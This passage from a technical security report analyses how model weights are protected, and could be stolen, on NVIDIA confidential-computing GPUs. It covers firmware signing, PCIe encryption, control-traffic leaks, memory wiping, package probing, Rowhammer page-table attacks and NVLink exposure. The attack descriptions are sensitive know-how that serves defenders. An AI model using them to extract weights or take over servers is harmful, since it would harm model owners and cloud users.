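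NVIDIA's low rating may be correct, but debug access is one of the kinds of access that confidential mode is supposed to block, and it is unclear from the records whether the flaw worked with CC-On active. The owner cannot install this fix, because the host operator controls the flash memory that holds the VBIOS. The owner can only refuse to release the decryption key to a GPU whose attestation report shows old firmware.

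Some items in these bulletins matter less for the weights. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (9 October 2025) lists a flaw that could let a malicious virtual machine run code in the Virtual GPU Manager, the host software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines. That endangers the host, but a CVM with a whole GPU to itself is already designed not to trust the host. How often the bulletins appear matters more to an owner. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) dates the previous two to January 2026 and October 2025, so an owner who runs the same CVM image for half a year will probably miss at least one set of fixes.

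### NVIDIA's signing key

Secure boot depends on private keys that NVIDIA holds. With the right key, a dishonest employee, a thief, or NVIDIA itself acting under a government order could sign GSP firmware that copies the weights out of the CPR, and the FSP would accept it. They would still have to get the firmware onto the target GPU, which is easiest for a host operator or someone working with one.

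NVIDIA's other keys require similar trust. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each GPU. Anyone who kept a copy could build a device to impersonate that GPU, and a CVM that accepted the device as genuine would send it the weights.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argues that such controls would be a gift to hackers. The company has a strong commercial reason to keep that promise, since customers who found a backdoor would have good reason to leave. But outsiders have few ways to check it. NVIDIA has encrypted some of its GPU firmware since before Hopper, which makes it harder for both attackers and independent researchers to look for flaws.

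A model owner can limit the risk from newly signed firmware by keeping its own list of accepted versions and releasing the decryption key only to GPUs that report one of them. This works as long as the code that measures the firmware reports it accurately, and it doesn't protect against a flaw or backdoor in a version already on the list.

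## How weights travel encrypted between CPU and GPU

The 140 GB of weights travel from the CVM's private memory to the GPU through shared memory and over the PCIe connection, where the host operator can record and alter the traffic. NVIDIA's software therefore encrypts them again for the transfer. Outsiders have studied the control messages on the same connection in detail, but they know less about the weight transfer because the code that handles it is closed source.

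### The path of a single block

NVIDIA's software splits a large transfer into blocks. On the B200, a Blackwell GPU, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured blocks of about 517 KB for data coming back from the GPU. At that size, the 140 GB would make about 270,000 blocks. Each block goes through these steps:

1. Software in the CVM decrypts part of the owner's file, and the block sits in private memory as plaintext.
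2. The CUDA driver encrypts the block with AES-GCM, a standard encryption method, under a session key that the CVM shares with the GPU. It also computes an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key and on every bit of the ciphertext.
3. The driver writes the ciphertext and the tag to the bounce buffer. The host operator can read and change them there.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches them over PCIe.
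5. The copy engine computes the tag again with its own copy of the key. If the two tags match, the decrypted block goes into the CPR. If they differ, the decryption fails with an error.

Nertney describes this sequence for the H100. Gu and colleagues think weights probably take this route, though they could not observe it directly. A host operator who copied the bounce buffer throughout loading would get 140 GB of ciphertext, which is no more useful than the encrypted file on the provider's disks. An operator who changed the ciphertext could make loading fail but could not choose what the GPU receives.

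### How the CVM and the GPU agree on keys

The NVIDIA driver and the GSP create the session keys when the driver loads in the CVM. They follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and opening an encrypted channel to it. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side picks a secret number, sends the other a value computed from it, and combines the value it receives with its own secret. Both sides compute the same master secret, but someone who records the two messages cannot feasibly compute it.

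The host carries these messages, so it could try to run one exchange with the CVM and a separate one with the GPU, posing as each to the other. A Diffie-Hellman exchange alone does not prevent this, so the driver must also verify that it is exchanging keys with a genuine GPU.

Sources differ on whether attestation comes before or after the encryption keys are set up. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the driver and the GSP agree on the master secret earlier, during start-up. An encrypted session therefore does not show that anyone has checked the GPU's attestation report, so the owner should hold back the weights until that check is complete.

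On the H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the master secret:

| GPU unit | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Control calls (2), small memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) |
| SEC2 | 6 | Signed or encrypted commands from ordinary programs (2) and from kernel drivers (2), commands to wipe memory (2) |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data: 8 logical engines, each with separate keys for the two directions and for ordinary programs and kernel drivers |

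Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. Using a different key for each direction also stops the host from sending the CVM's own messages back to the CVM as if they came from the GPU.

But the keys may not protect one program's data from another in the same CVM. Gu and colleagues found that all channels on one copy engine share its keys, and that CUDA fetches an ordinary program's keys into the program itself. A malicious program that used the same copy engine as the program loading the weights might therefore obtain the key that protects them. A host operator working with that program could then decrypt PCIe traffic they had recorded. The researchers did not test this attack, and the driver may have a safeguard they did not describe. Until someone tests it, an owner should not rely on PCIe encryption to separate programs in the same CVM.

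The driver normally shuts the GPU down when no program is using it, which would force a reset in confidential mode. Nertney therefore tells developers to run nvidia-persistenced, a background program that keeps the driver loaded between jobs.

### How counters defeat replay

The tag shows that a block came from someone with the key, but not that the block is new. A host operator could record block 1,000, which has a valid tag, and send it again in place of block 1,001. The model would then contain the wrong numbers in one place, and the owner might not notice.

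AES-GCM prevents this with an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that goes into the encryption along with the key. The sender increases the IV after every message, so the same plaintext produces different ciphertext each time. The receiver keeps its own count rather than relying on an IV in the message. When the repeated block 1,000 arrives, the copy engine checks it with the IV for block 1,001, and the tag does not match. The check also fails if a block is missing or out of order. Gu and colleagues found that each copy-engine channel keeps two counters, one for each direction.

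The same key and IV must never be used to encrypt two different messages. Otherwise, an observer could combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the encryption and get the difference between the two plaintexts. Encrypting 270,000 blocks of weights uses a tiny fraction of the 2^96 possible IVs, and NVIDIA's software replaces the key before they run out. A software bug that reset a counter would be a more realistic danger. Channels on the same copy engine also share a key but count separately, so NVIDIA must keep their IVs from coinciding. Neither Nertney nor Gu and colleagues explain how.

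### What the host can see in the control traffic

Moving and using the weights also requires many smaller messages, such as commands to allocate memory and signals that a job is done. Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of data path between the CVM and the GPU: CUDA, the wiping of released memory, control calls, small memory transfers, fault reports and unified memory.

The kernel driver sends control calls to the GSP through one queue in shared memory, and the GSP replies through another. The driver encrypts the content of each call, but the queue headers and a table of memory addresses stay in plaintext. The table's first entry is the table's own address, so a program on the host can easily find it by checking the start of every 4,096-byte page for a value that equals the page's address. From the table, the program can locate 63 slots for calls and 63 for replies.

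The host can read each message's sequence number and slot count in the headers. Gu and colleagues report that when a message fills more than one slot, the slot count reveals the type of command with high accuracy. The host can also change the pointers that mark which slot to read or write next, which might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers call this a partial loss of integrity but do not report carrying out such an attack. If the GSP counts messages the way the copy engines do, it should reject a repeated or reordered command, but the study does not establish whether it does. The exposed fields do not contain weights, but they reveal what the driver is doing and when.

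**Small memory transfers.** The host firewall also blocks the driver's direct route into GPU memory, so the driver sends the GSP requests to read or write small pieces of it. The GSP and the driver encrypt this data in both directions. Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 such transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one CVM, with sizes from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took about the same time regardless of size, because the control call took up most of that time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

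A host that watches the queue can therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but cannot see what they contain. The weights do not travel this way, since even 4,394 transfers of 4,096 bytes add up to only 18 MB. The researchers suggest making every call take the same time or adding random delays.

When a GPU program accesses memory it should not, the GSP encrypts a fault report and puts it in a shared buffer for the driver. The only leak Gu and colleagues found in this process is the fault pointer, which is stored in registers the host can access.

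Some weights may travel through CUDA's unified memory, a single address space that covers both CPU and GPU memory and is managed by the UVM driver. Programs often load data from pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in place, because the GPU can normally read it directly. According to Nertney, the GPU can't do this in confidential mode, so the UVM driver handles pinned memory with encrypted transfers instead.

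The UVM driver starts this system by sending signed commands to SEC2, which uses them to set up 16 pairs of channels. In each pair, one channel launches jobs and the other tracks their progress. Later jobs arrive encrypted, and the GPU decrypts them inside the CPR before running them. Gu and colleagues found no leak in this part.

The researchers did find a weakness in the SEC2 channel that sets it up. The channel's queue, pointers and semaphores (small values that signal when a job is finished) are in shared memory, unencrypted and unsigned. A host could point SEC2 to a different list of commands, but SEC2 should refuse any command without a valid signature. Forged semaphores are harder to rule out because nothing protects them, and the channel that wipes memory has the same weakness. SEC2 cannot encrypt, which probably explains why its signals are exposed. The researchers recommend protecting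 these fields as well.

### The closed path that carries the weights

Most of the 140 GB travels through CUDA, which handles bulk data copies to the GPU. Gu and colleagues could not inspect CUDA's code, so they mark its confidentiality and integrity as unknown in their summary of the data paths.

The researchers saw CUDA use two sets of session keys, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines. From this they infer that CUDA encrypts large items, such as weights and GPU program code, for the copy engines. It probably encrypts smaller items, such as a job's arguments and launch settings, for SEC2. They call this account "reasoned speculation", and much of it describes what CUDA must do to be secure, which is not evidence that CUDA does it.

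Two performance studies provide better evidence, although neither was designed to test security. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* counted calls to OpenSSL's decryption function while a program copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the CPU. It recorded 17,505 calls, which decrypted 8.44 GiB in total. That is slightly more than the program copied, so the bulk data evidently arrived encrypted. But loading weights moves data in the opposite direction, from the CPU to the GPU.

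Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, provide evidence that data is encrypted in both directions. They stopped the CVM's copy of OpenSSL from using the processor instructions that speed up AES, then sent data both ways at once. The combined speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. If CUDA sent data to the GPU unencrypted, that direction should have kept most of its speed. CUDA therefore very probably encrypts the data it sends to the GPU, including weights.

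These measurements do not rule out a mistake that exposes a small part of the data, or a second, unencrypted copy that CUDA leaves in shared memory. A more direct test would load a file filled with a known pattern and search the shared memory for it from the hypervisor. Gu and colleagues used the hypervisor to examine the memory for control calls, but do not report searching for weights.

NVIDIA makes a stronger claim. Nertney writes that "Any request or response which enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted" and that the bounce buffer will contain only encrypted data. He also lists synchronization signals among the data that NVIDIA encrypts. These claims are too broad for the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested, where the queue headers, SEC2's signed commands and its semaphores were all in plaintext. Nertney warns in the white paper that early-access releases may not support all its claims,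 but Gu and colleagues ran their tests after general release. For the weights themselves, NVIDIA's claim agrees with the available evidence, though outsiders have only indirect measurements to support it.

### Trusted I/O would remove the bounce buffer

Trusted I/O is a newer design that would give the GPU access to the CVM's private memory. The CVM would first verify the GPU and accept it into its trusted area, and the GPU could then fetch the weights without a bounce buffer. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

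According to Gu and colleagues, both versions rely on the same standards. SPDM authenticates the GPU, as it does now. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe traffic, a job that CUDA and the drivers now do in software. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device enters and leaves the trusted state. Under TDX Connect, each trusted request carries a marker bit. The CPU's IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory a device may use, then limits the GPU to the memory of its own CVM.

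Besides fixing the speed problem, this would give developers fewer chances to leave data unencrypted in shared memory by mistake. Queue headers and semaphores could stay in private memory, and the closed-source CUDA code would no longer have to encrypt each block of weights correctly. Someone watching the connection could still see when data moves and roughly how much.

Trusted I/O would also require more trust in the GPU. A compromised GPU currently receives only what the CVM sends it, but with trusted I/O it could read any private memory that the CVM had opened to it. A flaw in the IOMMU, or in the CPU firmware that manages the IOMMU, could also give the wrong device access to that memory.

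The tests published up to the summer of 2026 did not use trusted I/O for NVIDIA's GPUs. Gu and colleagues expected it to arrive with Blackwell, but the release notes they cite for NVIDIA's driver 590 list only transfers through bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19 added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, and Linux developers planned more for later versions. In May, Yin and Wang left TDISP to future work. In June, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* used a newer kernel, Linux 7.0.9, and NVIDIA's driver 595.71.05, but its transfers still went through bounce buffers. These tests do not cover software released in the autumn, but an owner should assume that a server uses bounce buffers unless the provider can show otherwise.

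### What encryption adds to loading time

Encryption makes transfers to the GPU several times slower. In 2023, Nertney put the limit for the H100 at about 4 GB per second. At that rate, each of two H100s would need 17.5 seconds to receive its 70 GB half of the model. Yin and Wang measured higher speeds on newer GPUs. Confidential mode reduced the speed from 55.32 to 10.03 GB per second on an H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory, and from 55.48 to 11.26 on a B300, the more powerful successor to the B200. At the H200's speeds, 70 GB would take about 7 seconds to transfer in confidential mode, compared with 1.3 seconds without it.

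*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found a similar limit of about 10 GB per second on the B200 and traced it to the CPU, where about one core at a time encrypts the data for each GPU. Using more threads did not help, and with 16 threads the transfer speed to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB per second. Yin and Wang partly overcame the limit by running several processes, each with its own CUDA context (a separate session with the GPU), and reached 34.18 GB per second on the B300.

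How a program makes its transfers can matter more than the speed of the encryption. Yin and Wang found that a small transfer had a fixed overhead of about 330 microseconds. In confidential mode, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took 287 seconds to load with a standard loader and 8.4 seconds with their own loader, which reuses a pool of contexts.

An owner who loads a model once and runs it for weeks will hardly notice the longer loading times in confidential mode, but they matter more when several models take turns on one GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this on an H100 with three models of 16 to 27 GB, only one of which was in GPU memory at a time. The server completed 45–70% more requests without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced throughput by 31–41%. With a 40-second deadline, the server answered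 about 50% of requests in time in confidential mode and 70% without it. Once a model was loaded, requests ran at the same speed in both modes, so the longer loading times caused nearly all of the loss.

### What encryption adds to inference

After loading, the weights stay on the GPU and the arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed for large matrix multiplications on a B300. The remaining slowdown comes from communication, because the CPU keeps sending new jobs to the GPU and reading back the words the GPU generates.

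*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that launching a single job on the B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.45. A synthetic test that imitated a language model needed about 181 launches for each step of text generation. A step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when the CPU launched each job separately, but only 1.04 times as long when the program recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can run from a single launch.

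This explains why published results for whole models differ so much. The older benchmarks used Hopper GPUs. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found small performance losses, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger ones under steady traffic.

| Study | Hardware and workload | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
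|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100, 8-billion-parameter model, one request at a time | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100, compressed 70-billion-parameter model, one request at a time | About 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 7-billion-parameter model, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 30-billion-parameter model, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
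| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | One B200, standard serving software | 35–39% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | One B200, patched software with full CUDA graphs | Under 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, several workloads | 13–27% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0–7.5% |

Zhu and colleagues found a slowdown of about 0% with a model that produced only 2.5 tokens per second even without confidential mode. The GPU took so long over each token that the extra communication made little difference, and a faster setup would probably slow down more.

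Wang and colleagues report drops of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed, whereas the table divides it by the normal speed. They did not measure which part of the system caused the slowdown, and they suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar servers.

The two B200 results suggest that better software can remove nearly all of the performance loss. But the benchmark lists an 8-billion-parameter model for the standard software and a 72-billion-parameter model for the patched version. Larger models tend to lose less performance, so model size may account for part of the improvement.

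Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once because they had the hardware for a limited time, so they rely on those tests only for large effects. One large effect appeared in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. By default, vLLM copies results back while it prepares the next step, to save time. In confidential mode, the copies block the program and the overlap makes it slower. Turning off the overlap with a single setting recovered 57% of the lost speed.

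The performance loss in NVIDIA's figures averages 3.9% across 14 combinations of load and input length, although its post advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Two of the serving programs in the test were patched for confidential mode. The model needs about 397 GB at one byte per parameter, more than a single B300 can hold, so the results also include the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. The post lists the time until the first word appears among the metrics NVIDIA collected, but its table omits it. Wang and colleagues found that this delay grew by 21.8% and 27.8% for their two models on the H100.

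An owner who sees a loss of 30% or more should therefore update and adjust the serving software before they consider turning off confidential mode.

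## Weights in GPU memory during computation

After loading, each of the two H100s holds about 70 GB of weights as plaintext in its HBM. Encryption no longer protects them, so they are safe only if the GPU blocks outside access to the Compute Protected Region (CPR) and nobody taps the memory chips inside the package.

### How the GPU keeps the host out

The CPR takes up most of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the small part outside it can hold encrypted data on its way to another GPU.

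On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read GPU memory over PCIe through windows that map parts of it into the CPU's address space. They could therefore copy the weights without accessing the customer's virtual machine. In CC-On mode, the PCIe firewall blocks access through these windows to the compute protected region (CPR) of GPU memory.

The evidence that the firewall covers memory as well as control registers is indirect. It comes from the owner's driver, which must go through the GSP because the firewall blocks it too. Gu and colleagues scanned the registers from the host but do not report trying to read the CPR.

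The copy engines encrypt all data that leaves the CPR, but they may move data within it as plaintext. The CPR therefore keeps the host out but does not separate programs that share the GPU. That separation depends on the GPU's page tables, which record where in memory each program's data is and what the program may access.

### Whether Blackwell and Rubin encrypt HBM

Nertney's white paper establishes that Hopper's HBM is unencrypted. For Blackwell, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but no public NVIDIA document appears to confirm this. The paper is a study of speed and may use "encrypted" loosely for memory that the host cannot read. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs as an improvement over Hopper, and it would have good reason to advertise encrypted HBM too if Blackwell had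 it.

The claims about Rubin are ambiguous about memory encryption. NVIDIA promises on its product page to protect the GPU's memory, but access control alone could provide that protection. VentureBeat reports that Rubin encrypts every bus, which might include the connection between the GPU and its HBM, or only the connections that leave the package.

Encrypted HBM is possible in principle, but the encryption engine would have to match the HBM's speed. Until NVIDIA documents such an engine, a model owner should assume that the weights are plaintext in the HBM of all three generations.

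### Erasing weights from released memory

Programs also release memory while the CVM is running, for example when an inference server unloads one model to make room for another. The old weights would remain in that memory if nothing erased them. In confidential mode, the kernel driver writes a list of commands that fill the released memory with zeros, signs the list and places it in shared memory. SEC2 checks the signature and carries out the commands.

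The driver splits a large area into smaller pieces. SEC2 signals after each piece so the driver can reuse the space that held that piece's signature. After the last piece, SEC2 flushes the GPU's caches and sends a final signal that the whole area is clear.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver signs the commands but does not encrypt them, so the host can read them but cannot change them without SEC2 detecting it. The commands contain no weights, but they probably reveal how much memory a program has released. A release of 70 GB, for example, would suggest that the server has unloaded a model.

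The second weakness is that nothing protects the completion signals. A host could forge one before SEC2 had finished, and the driver might then give memory that still held old weights to another program. The host would gain nothing from this without an accomplice running code in the CVM, because the memory is still inside the CPR. Gu and colleagues did not carry out such an attack, and the driver may have other safeguards.

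Older drivers signed these commands with a key that they also used for other work. Newer drivers have a separate signing key and an encryption key that nothing uses yet, which Gu and colleagues take as a hint that NVIDIA may later encrypt the commands. Encryption would hide the commands from the host, but it would not protect the completion signals, because SEC2 cannot encrypt anything it sends back.

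### What happens at reset

A host operator can reset the GPU at any time and might try to read its memory before it is erased. This resembles a cold-boot attack, in which someone restarts a computer and reads the data left in its memory chips, which keep their contents briefly without power.

The lock that blocks access to GPU memory during a mode change is meant to prevent this. Nertney says that firmware erases the memory, the registers and the small memories on the GPU chip before handing over the GPU. According to the patents that Gu and colleagues read, SEC2 can also trigger a reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible over PCIe.

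Deleting the keys also protects the weights after the machine is used for other work. If the session keys survived the reset, someone who later extracted them from the GPU could decrypt PCIe traffic that the host had recorded while the weights were loading. The CVM's copy of the keys must also be destroyed when the CVM shuts down.

The evidence for the reset comes almost entirely from NVIDIA's documents and patents. Gu and colleagues traced the driver's calls for erasing released memory but do not report checking whether any data survived. Researchers could test the reset by filling an H100's memory with a known pattern, switching the GPU to CC-Off and checking whether any of the pattern remained.

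### Opening the package

An attacker could also try to bypass the access controls by reading the HBM directly. They would have to remove the package's protective layers without breaking the chips, then attach probes to the dense wiring between the GPU and its memory. The opened GPU would have to keep working, because the owner sends the weights only to a GPU that passes attestation, and the HBM loses its contents without power.

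Like NVIDIA, Gu and colleagues leave this attack out of scope. They say it is difficult and would probably damage the chip, but they cite no successful attempt and do not estimate the cost.

The risk of damage is a weaker deterrent for a cloud company or government that wants a valuable model. Such an attacker can practice on spare GPUs, and each failure costs one GPU, far less than training a comparable model. If the weights were split evenly between two H100s, the attacker would have to extract them from both packages, since each would hold only half. An owner who expects such an attacker has to control who can remove a GPU from the building, because NVIDIA does not promise to stop this kind of attack.

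### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer is a way to change memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. Reading a cell activates its whole row, which makes the charge in neighboring rows leak slightly. If a program activates one row often enough before the chip refreshes its neighbors, some of their bits flip.

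Researchers have known about Rowhammer attacks on CPU memory for over a decade. In 2025 and 2026 they published five on NVIDIA GPUs, all of which caused bit flips in GDDR6, the memory in many of NVIDIA's workstation and gaming cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest attack and compares it with the other four. On the cards tested, a bit flipped after as few as 12,300 activations within the chip's 32-millisecond refresh period.

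GDDR6 chips have a built-in defense that detects frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbors early. It can track only about 16 rows at a time, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to hide the one used in the attack.

*GPUHammer* (2025), the first of the five, found 8 bit flips in four banks (sections of memory) of an RTX A6000, a workstation card. It used bit flips to alter a model's weights and reduce its accuracy, which does not help anyone steal the model.

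By April 2026, three more attacks had gone further by changing the GPU's page tables. The attacker fills a vulnerable row with page-table entries, then flips a bit in one of them so that entry points to another page table. The attacker's program can then edit that second table and give itself access to any address in GPU memory, including the weights of a model that another user is running.

From there, the attacker may be able to take over the server's CPU too. Andrew Kwong, a co-author of the GDDRHammer attack, says in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) that his team gained access to all of the CPU's memory. GDDRHammer and a similar attack, GeForge, work only if the server's IOMMU is off, a common default. The third attack, GPUBreach, works with the IOMMU on by exploiting newly discovered memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver, according to Semiconductor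 Engineering (2026). VPNCentral's *GPUBreach can turn a GPU Rowhammer flaw into full system compromise* reports that the researchers behind GPUBreach also list leaking language-model weights among its consequences, which is plausible because the attack gives access to all of the GPU's memory.

GPUThor causes far more bit flips than the earlier attacks because it activates the target's neighbor more often than it activates the decoys. This is difficult on a GPU because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row when they come from one group of threads. Lin and colleagues avoided the merging by spreading the requests across several groups and different parts of the row. They also inferred that the memory's defense probably acts only once every 72 refresh intervals, which let them use longer attack patterns. With error correction off, GPUThor took 1.1 minutes to take over a server with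 an RTX A6000, while GPUHammer's method took almost 22 hours.

The flip rates in this table come from Lin and colleagues, who took those for the earlier attacks from the original papers.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | What the attacker achieved | Did error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Reduced a model's accuracy | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the server, with the IOMMU off | Yes |
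| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the server, with the IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the server, with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the server, even with error correction on | No |

### Whether error correction is enough

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the GPU detect and correct errors. In July 2025 NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defense against Rowhammer on GPUs. Lin and colleagues agree that ECC was enough against the first four attacks, which produced too few bit flips to defeat it, but dispute that it still is.

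The GPUThor paper infers that NVIDIA's error-correcting code (ECC) on these cards protects each 16-byte block separately. The code corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but it can treat three as a single error and change the wrong bit. With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors in four banks of the RTX A6000, plus one triple error that the GPU wrongly reported as corrected. The triple error was enough to take over the server with the IOMMU on.

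Attackers can also exploit the detected errors. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop all programs after such an error, and until then the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. Lin and colleagues took over the server in less than 1 millisecond, though this version of the attack works only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions suitable for the attack.

ECC still makes the attack much slower. Finding usable bit flips without crashing the GPU took about four days, and the final stage took under two minutes. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim that ECC prevents these attacks, but the researchers could test only one card with ECC on, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three did not allow them to enable it.

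Lin and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. The researchers recommend stronger codes and better defenses inside the memory chips. In the meantime, administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the GPU's counter largely stops counting after a few thousand.

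### What this means for HBM and CC-On

None of the five attacks has flipped a bit in HBM, and none of the published results comes from a GPU in CC-On mode. GPUThor worked on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which belong to the generation before Hopper and do not support CC-On mode.

Outside researchers have tested Rowhammer on HBM in only two NVIDIA GPUs. *GPUHammer* reports no flips on an A100, and Lin and colleagues found none on an A30. The A100 result is weak evidence of resistance, because GPUHammer's patterns caused only 8 flips on the RTX A6000, where GPUThor later caused 57,247 in the same number of banks. The A30 test used the stronger patterns but covered only 1 GB of memory. Newer kinds of HBM also correct some errors on the chip, but Lin and colleagues warn that multiple flips could defeat this too. GDDR6 cards vary in vulnerability. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers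 found flips on most of the 25 they tested, while GPUThor caused none on several newer ones.

Even if someone made Rowhammer work on an H100, these attacks would not directly help the host operator, because the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the weights, and in CC-On mode only software in the CVM can do that. But someone with a limited account in the CVM could use them to change the page tables and read another program's weights. The CPR would not prevent this, because the attacker's program and the weights would both be inside it.

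Taking over the CPU should be harder in CC-On mode. The GPU cannot read or write the CVM's private memory, so a changed page table should not give access to it. But GPUBreach exploits bugs in the driver, which runs inside the CVM, and nobody has published a test of whether that would work in CC-On mode.

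## Links between GPUs

Developers split a model across several GPUs when it is too large for one or runs too slowly on it, and the GPUs exchange data continuously while the model runs. This data travels over NVLink, which on an eight-GPU server passes through NVSwitches, switch chips on the same board. Newer servers encrypt this traffic, but Hopper servers do not. The risk this poses to the weights on Hopper depends on how the developer splits the model.

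### What crosses NVLink

The 140 GB model needs at least two H100s, but operators often use all eight in a server. Each GPU then holds 17.5 GB of weights and has most of its 80 GB free for the conversations in progress. The model also runs faster, because eight GPUs read the weights from memory at the same time.

The usual method for inference is tensor parallelism, which gives each of the eight GPUs an eighth of every layer. Each GPU takes the same input and multiplies it by its share of the weights. The GPUs then add up their partial results over NVLink, and the sum becomes the input to the next step. These intermediate results, called activations, depend on both the user's text and the weights, but the weights stay on their own GPUs.

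Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers. The GPUs normally add up their results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. At 2 bytes per number, each sum is about 16 KB, so one token produces about 2.6 MB of sums. After roughly 53,000 tokens, the sums total more than 140 GB, although no weights have crossed NVLink.

Weights cross the links between GPUs in two common situations. The first is when a program loads the whole model onto one GPU, which then sends 122.5 GB of it to the other seven. Owners may be tempted to do this in confidential mode because the encrypted path from the CPU is slow. They can avoid the transfer between GPUs by having each GPU load its own 17.5 GB from the CPU.

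The second is sharded training, in which each GPU stores an eighth of every layer, collects the other seven-eighths just before it computes that layer, and then discards them. In one pass through the model, every GPU receives 122.5 GB of weights over NVLink and sends its own 17.5 GB. Someone who recorded all of one GPU's NVLink traffic during that pass would have the complete model. Developers also use this method for smaller fine-tuning jobs on a single server, although training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch takes far more than eight GPUs.

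### What activations reveal about the weights

Someone who recorded the traffic between GPUs during tensor-parallel inference would have input-output pairs for each half of every layer. They would also have each GPU's partial result, which depends on only an eighth of that half's weights. The recordings would also expose information about users' text.

If each half were a single matrix, 8,192 independent inputs and their outputs would be enough to calculate its weights with ordinary algebra, apart from rounding errors. In a real model, each GPU applies several matrices separated by nonlinear functions between exchanges, so this calculation does not work directly. The attacker could instead train a substitute for each half-layer on the recorded inputs and outputs. That should be easier than imitating the whole model from its final answers, but it is unclear how much data it would take or how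 close the copy would be.

The closest published attacks that Gu and colleagues cite reconstructed models from PCIe and memory traffic. PCIe carries the weights during loading, so those attacks do not show that activations are enough to reconstruct a model. Gu and colleagues could not examine NVLink traffic because their server did not support the multi-GPU mode. The owner of a very valuable model should treat recorded activations as a possible way to recover the weights, though a much harder one than recording the weights during loading.

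### One GPU per virtual machine

The first Hopper releases avoided the problem by not using NVLink. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, early-access users could assign several GPUs to one CVM, but each GPU had to work independently. The general release, which came with CUDA 12.4, supported only one GPU per CVM. In the August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), this limit still applied to the single-GPU mode, although a server could by then run several CVMs with one GPU each.

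This arrangement adds no switches or other GPUs to the TCB, but it limits model size. To fit the 140 GB model on an H100, its owner would have to compress it to one byte per parameter, which would leave 10 GB free. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the uncompressed weights would fit but leave almost no room to run the model.

### Protected PCIe

Protected PCIe is Hopper's mode for larger models. It assigns all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches of an HGX H100 or H200 server to one CVM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is still encrypted, but traffic over NVLink is not. NVIDIA said in its announcement that it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

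According to Gu and colleagues, without dedicated encryption hardware in the links, the sending GPU would encrypt the data and write it to the small part of its memory outside the CPR. The receiving GPU would copy it from there and decrypt it into its own CPR. In the Llama 2 example, the GPUs would have to do this 160 times for every token.

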